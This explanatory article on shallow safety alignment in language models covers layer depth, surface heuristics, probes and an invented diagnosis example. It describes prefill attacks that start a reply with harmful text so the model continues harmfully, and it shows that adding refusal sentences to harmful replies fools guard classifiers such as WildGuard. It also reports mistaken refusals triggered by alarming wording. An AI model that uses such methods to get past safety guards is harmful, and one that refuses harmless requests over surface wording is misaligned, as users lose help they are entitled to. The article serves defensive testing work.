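The closest evidence comes from tests of behaviour. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) compared models of different sizes within five families and found that larger models were generally no better at resisting harmful openings. In one family, they did worse. This suggests that size alone won't solve the problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers, since larger models usually have wider layers as well as more of them. The test could also have missed moderate differences between models, because it counted an attack on a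 request as successful if any of many attempts worked, and the success rate was close to 100% for most models.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) separates the effects of size and safety training more directly, though it studies a different failure, in which models learn harmful behaviour when reinforcement learning rewards it. In one environment, larger chat models showed little of this behaviour. Two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned it about as strongly as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size largely did not, so the protection came from safety training. The experiment did not measure where in a reply that training took effect.

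Developers' safety reports often include tests of whole conversations. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports single-turn and multi-turn safety tests, and describes the model's multi-turn behaviour as broadly similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Multi-turn tests differ from tests of long replies because each turn gives the model a new set of first tokens. A token-shallow model could do well by opening every reply to a harmful message with a refusal. It could also do badly for reasons unrelated to token depth, such as failing to recognise a harmful request that the user has spread over several messages.

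## How to tell which kind of shallowness a model has

A user who gets a dangerous answer cannot tell whether the model has too few layers, follows a surface heuristic, or learned to refuse only in its first few tokens. Developers can find out, but they need a separate test for each property, because finding one is weak evidence about the others.

### Which combinations have known examples

In this table, "few" means a handful of layers, whatever the task. By definition, a network with too few layers for its task cannot compute the core rule.

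| Layers and rule | Token sense does not apply | Token-shallow | Safety training also acts late in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few layers, exact algorithm | A one-layer transformer built to compute parity | No known example | No known example |
| Few layers, surface heuristic | The two-layer network that follows x₃ instead of XOR | No known example | No known example |
| Many layers, no heuristic found | The 64-layer critic in the ant maze | No known example | No known example |
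| Many layers, surface heuristic | BERT on HANS | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Gemma-2-9B-IT after recovery training |

The top two rows have gaps because researchers have had little reason to measure token depth in a four-layer chat model, since useful chat models have dozens of layers. The third row has gaps because no set of tests can rule out every heuristic in a chat model, although a test can reveal a particular one.

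Gemma's place in the table is based on figures from Zhang and colleagues. The unmodified model almost never refused late in a harmful answer, which is a sign of token-shallow alignment. It also refused 14.0% of XSTest's harmless requests that contain alarming words, but at most 1.5% of the questions in seven ordinary benchmarks, so wording probably caused many of its mistaken refusals.

Safety guards can also rely on surface heuristics, even when they have many layers. A guard is a classifier, usually built from a language model, that reads a request and a reply and labels the reply harmful or harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the data used to train some guards. In one training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful", so a guard could learn that refusal wording means a reply is safe.

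To test whether a guard model relies on refusal wording to judge a reply harmless, one can add a refusal sentence to harmful replies and change nothing else. For WildGuard-7B, at least one of three such sentences placed at the start changed the verdict to harmless for 37.7% of the harmful replies. Unrelated control sentences did so for only 0.7%. Two guards whose training data contained more varied safe replies had rates of 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their control rates. Refusal sentences in the middle or at the end of a reply also changed verdicts, so this heuristic isn't specific to the first few tokens.

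### Three inferences that fail

A model with few layers doesn't necessarily use a heuristic. The number of layers limits which rules a network can represent, but those rules may include a short, exact one, as with parity. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) trained transformers on 50 chains of functions and tested them on all 3,125 possible chains. Even a one-layer transformer could handle new chains if it wrote out each intermediate result, but a transformer needed at least two or three layers to give the final result directly.

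The guard results don't clearly support the inference. Smaller guards were fooled more often than larger ones from the same family, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average, but they differ in more than their number of layers. One of the two guards with varied training data also did much better than the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, despite having only 4 billion parameters.

A model that refuses late in a reply may still be judging wording rather than content. Recovery training made Gemma refuse far more often late in harmful replies, but its rate of mistaken refusals on XSTest hardly changed, falling from 14.0% to 12.8%. Recovery examples change where refusals appear without changing which requests call for one, so a word that marked harmful requests before the training marks them just as well afterwards.

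Stock refusals may encourage a model to refuse because of particular words. In one experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used 256 harmful training requests, added a stock refusal only to the roughly 51 replies whose requests contained a chosen keyword, and then tested the model on harmless requests with the same keyword. From this and two related experiments, it concludes that both the regularity of the replies and their association with particular words affect mistaken refusals. Recovery examples that always end in the same phrase could carry the same risk.

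Even ordinary wording can trigger a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful phrases from harmful training examples and studied the wording that remained. In the model's internal representations, harmless requests that it refused were closer to this wording than those it answered. A test that uses only words like "bomb" could therefore miss a heuristic based on ordinary wording.

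Refusals can depend more on whether a request is harmful than on how it is worded. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming wording. A Qwen model refused every harmful request in either wording. It refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming wording and 8% of those without. In a second comparison, where refusals were less frequent, removing the alarming words from harmful requests lowered the refusal rate only from 66% to 59%. The effect of wording appeared mainly as mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

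A model that stops refusing after a bad start to its reply can still represent the harm internally. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers could detect harm from the internal activations of models that had stopped refusing, and the signal at an inserted marker became clearer as the harmful reply grew longer.

A model that has stopped refusing unsafe requests may still give harmless replies. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) started replies to unsafe requests with various short cues and used a classifier to label refusal and harm separately. Among the replies that did not refuse, 62% were labelled harmful with no cue, 1% with one cue and 89% with another. Testers should therefore measure harmful content as well as refusals.

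### A worked diagnosis

In an invented example, a shop that sells cleaning products trains a small assistant to refuse requests that would lead someone to mix products into a toxic gas. The assistant and the reward model that scores its replies during training each have eight layers. The assistant answers some harmful requests, and the reward model sometimes scores those answers above a refusal.

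The developers plan three tests. Each kind of shallowness predicts different results and calls for a different remedy:

| | Too few layers | Surface heuristic | Token-shallow alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add layers, with the same number of parameters and the same data | Training error falls | Training error stays low overall, with most errors on rare exceptions | Training error stays low |
| Test where the cue and the right label disagree | Errors grow with the number of steps a request requires | Errors follow the cue | The decision at the start of the reply can be right in every group |
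| Measure divergence and start replies with part of a harmful answer | Errors occur even without the harmful opening | Errors occur even without the harmful opening | Refusals disappear after the opening, and divergence is high only at the start |
| Remedy | More layers, or written intermediate steps | Examples that break the correlation | Recovery examples |

**Adding layers.** Some requests name the products to mix. Others describe pouring leftovers from bottle to bottle, so the final mixture depends on up to twelve transfers. The developers train a 16-layer reward model with narrower layers and compare its training error with that of the original:

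| Training comparisons | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| The request names the products | 6% | 6% |
| The request describes transfers between bottles | 34% | 9% |

Eight layers seem to be too few for tracking the bottles. To check, the developers let the eight-layer model write down the contents of each bottle after every transfer. If its error also falls to about 9%, the model was limited by how many successive steps it could perform in one pass, and either adding layers or writing down the contents would fix the problem. The results give no reason to add layers for requests that name the products.

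**Separating the cue from the label.** The developers next write new requests that name the products, so that long computations do not affect the result. They vary whether a request is harmful and whether it contains an alarming word such as "fumes":

| Request | Assistant refuses | Reward model prefers a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming word | 98% | 97% |
| Harmful, no alarming word | 41% | 38% |
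| Harmless, alarming word | 66% | 70% |
| Harmless, no alarming word | 2% | 3% |

Both models rely heavily on the words. The assistant refuses to tell many customers how to avoid dangerous fumes and answers most harmful requests that do not mention them. The reward model's training error was only 6% because about one training example in twenty broke the pattern.

The developers should correct the reward model first, by adding harmful requests without alarming words and harmless requests with them to its training data. Otherwise, the assistant would learn the same rule again from the reward model's scores. If the reward model had done well in all four groups and only the assistant had failed, they would look for the cause in the assistant's own training.

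**Starting the reply badly.** The last test applies only to the assistant, because the reward model returns a score rather than a reply. The developers choose 200 harmful requests that the assistant normally refuses, since it would answer the others even without a harmful opening. When they start each reply with 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the assistant continues harmfully in 120 of the 200 cases. On harmful answers, the assistant's divergence from its base model is 2.6 at the first token and 0.1 at the twentieth. Both results suggest token-shallow alignment, so the assistant also needs recovery examples.

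Adding layers means training the model again, so that repair comes first, followed by the new examples for the reward model and then the assistant. Recovery training comes last because later fine-tuning can erase it. It can also increase mistaken refusals, so the developers should then repeat the second test.

### Changes that come with added layers

Adding layers to a network without changing their width also adds parameters. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) removed this confound when testing whether transformers with more layers are better at combining familiar words and structures in new ways. It compared models of different depths at three fixed sizes of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. All of them trained on about 131 billion tokens.

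Each transformer layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Petty and colleagues kept the attention part the same and narrowed the feed-forward part. If a model with n layers has feed-forward width f, adding k layers requires reducing that width by:

w = (1 − n/(n + k)) × (f + A/β)

Here A is the number of parameters in a layer outside the feed-forward part, and β is the number that each unit of feed-forward width adds. Suppose a model has 6 layers, represents each token by 512 values and has a feed-forward width of 2,048. A/β is then 1,024. Going to 12 layers with the same total number of parameters reduces the width by ½ × (2,048 + 1,024), or 1,536, to 512. At 18 layers, attention would use all the parameters. Keeping the number of parameters fixed therefore introduces a new confound, because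 a model with many layers may do badly only because its layers are too narrow. Petty and colleagues saw performance start to decline once the feed-forward width fell below the number of values that represent each token.

Within these limits, models with more layers did better on the new combinations, but most of the gain came from adding the first few layers. On COGS, a task that involves translating sentences into logical formulas, accuracy stopped improving after four to six layers. Even the deepest models consistently failed on new sentence structures, so most of the benefit of depth was in handling familiar words in new roles.

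Deeper models also predicted ordinary text better, which could explain the gain. To check this, Petty and colleagues stopped pretraining deeper models once they predicted text as well as a shallower one. The deeper models still did better on COGS, up to six layers, although this check used one run per condition.

One of their tasks, turning active sentences into passive ones, is more directly relevant to surface heuristics because its test sentences distinguish a rule based on grammar from one based on word position. The deepest models beat the shallowest at all three sizes, though the trend was uneven at the largest. So extra layers can help a model avoid a heuristic, unlike in Hermann and colleagues' artificial task, where a network with no hidden layer could already represent the best rule.

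The range of layers also affects the conclusion. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared 9 and 36 layers at 1.01 billion parameters and found that the deeper model was consistently better. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) tested a wider range at a similar size:

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,206 | 2.847 |
| 24 | 1,109 | 2.821 |
| 48 | 1,075 | 2.839 |
| 64 | 1,138 | 2.897 |
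| 80 | 1,112 | 2.978 |

Going from 12 layers to 24 would suggest that extra layers help, but going from 24 to 80 would suggest that they do harm. Developers should therefore test several depths before concluding that a model has enough layers.

Extra layers also change the optimisation problem, so a learning rate that suits one network may be wrong for another. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) trained networks with 8 and 16 layers of the same width. At the middle learning rate tested, the 8-layer network had a loss of 4.25 and the 16-layer network 4.26. At a rate three times as high, the losses were 4.23 and 4.84. Someone who tried only the higher rate would wrongly conclude that the extra layers did serious harm. The learning rate therefore needs to be tuned separately for each network.

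A developer can also add layers without adding parameters by reusing the same weights in each layer, which avoids making the layers narrower. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021), models whose layers shared weights outperformed versions with separate weights, despite having fewer parameters. But sharing weights makes every layer perform the same operation, which may itself favour some rules over others. A developer who gets the same result with narrower layers and with shared weights can be more confident that the number of layers caused it.

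### What training error can hide

High training error does not prove that a network has too few layers, because training can fail to find weights that would work, as in Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's theorem. Adding layers can make training harder. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* found that accuracy fell in models with very many layers, and attributed the drop to optimisation.

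Mistaken labels are another cause. If raters pick the wrong reply in 10% of comparisons at random, a reward model that has learned the right rule will still appear wrong about 10% of the time.

A successful training run is stronger evidence about whether a network has enough layers than a failed one. If the network reaches low error on new examples with at least one training method or set of starting weights, it has enough layers for those examples. If it fails, the developers should try other learning rates and starting weights, and training on intermediate steps, before they conclude that it has too few layers.

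Low training error can also mislead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that a network with many parameters may memorise the exceptions to a heuristic instead of learning the core feature. Its training error would be close to zero, but it would still follow the heuristic on new examples. So in the shop's layer test, the developers should also measure the error on new bottle requests. If only the training error fell, the 16-layer model may have memorised the answers.

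### Information that a model does not use

The classifiers that detect harm in a model's internal values are probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from those values. High accuracy shows that the values contain the information, but the model may not use it. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the values can include leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes between information that is available and information that the model causally uses.

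*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer the model has already computed. Researchers often prefer linear probes for this reason. But the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats it as an assumption that a linear probe reveals the features a model uses. Even a simple probe can pick up information the model doesn't use.

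Probes for harm can also rely on wording, so they need to be tested on the same four groups of requests as the assistant. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the harm signal averaged 0.98 for harmful requests both with and without alarming words. For harmless requests, it averaged 0.23 with alarming words and 0.04 without. The signal mostly followed harm, but wording affected it slightly.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its behaviour changes. Feng and colleagues took seven guards and suppressed a small set of attention heads and neurons associated with the refusal-wording heuristic. On average, the rate at which adding a refusal at the start caused mistakes fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the guards' ability to recognise real refusals hardly changed. This is much better evidence that those components contributed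 to the mistakes than a probe would provide.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Gemma usually refused after the software inserted a marker into its harmful reply. So information about harm could influence Gemma's behaviour at that point, but it did not when Gemma continued the reply without the marker. In the DeepSeek model they tested, the marker produced fewer refusals even though a probe detected almost all the harm, so the evidence that this information can influence behaviour is weaker for that model.

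### Which replies the testers score

Divergence curves from different experiments may not be comparable. Qi and colleagues measured Llama's divergence from its base model on another model's harmful answers. When they studied harmful fine-tuning, they compared the fine-tuned model with the original chat model on the fine-tuned model's own replies. The heights of the two curves cannot be compared because the models and texts differ.

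The choice of formula also matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two models in the earlier first-token example changes the divergence from about 2.9 to about 4.2. Fu and colleagues used the average of the two directions, which would be about 3.5 in this example.

Fu and colleagues also separated the effect of a token's position from the effect of the token itself. For each common token, they calculated the average divergence at the positions where it appeared and subtracted this from the token's own average. For example, if "Sure" had an average divergence of 3.0 and its positions averaged 1.8, they would attribute the remaining 1.2 to the token.

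Much of the divergence may have little to do with safety. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens at which a model diverged from a safer "teacher" model. Tokens relevant to safety made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the divergence, so more than half of the divergence came from function words and other differences of style. Testers can estimate how much divergence is unrelated to safety by measuring the divergence between the same two models on harmless requests, as *SAVeR$^2$* did.

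If a safety guard judges a recovery test, its own surface heuristic could also make a token-shallow model look as though it had recovered. The model may continue a harmful answer for several paragraphs and then add a refusal. Similar text misled the guards in Feng and colleagues' experiments, where WildGuard's failure rate reached 59% in the worst combination of dataset and position. To check for this error, testers can remove the refusal sentences and have the guard judge the remaining text.
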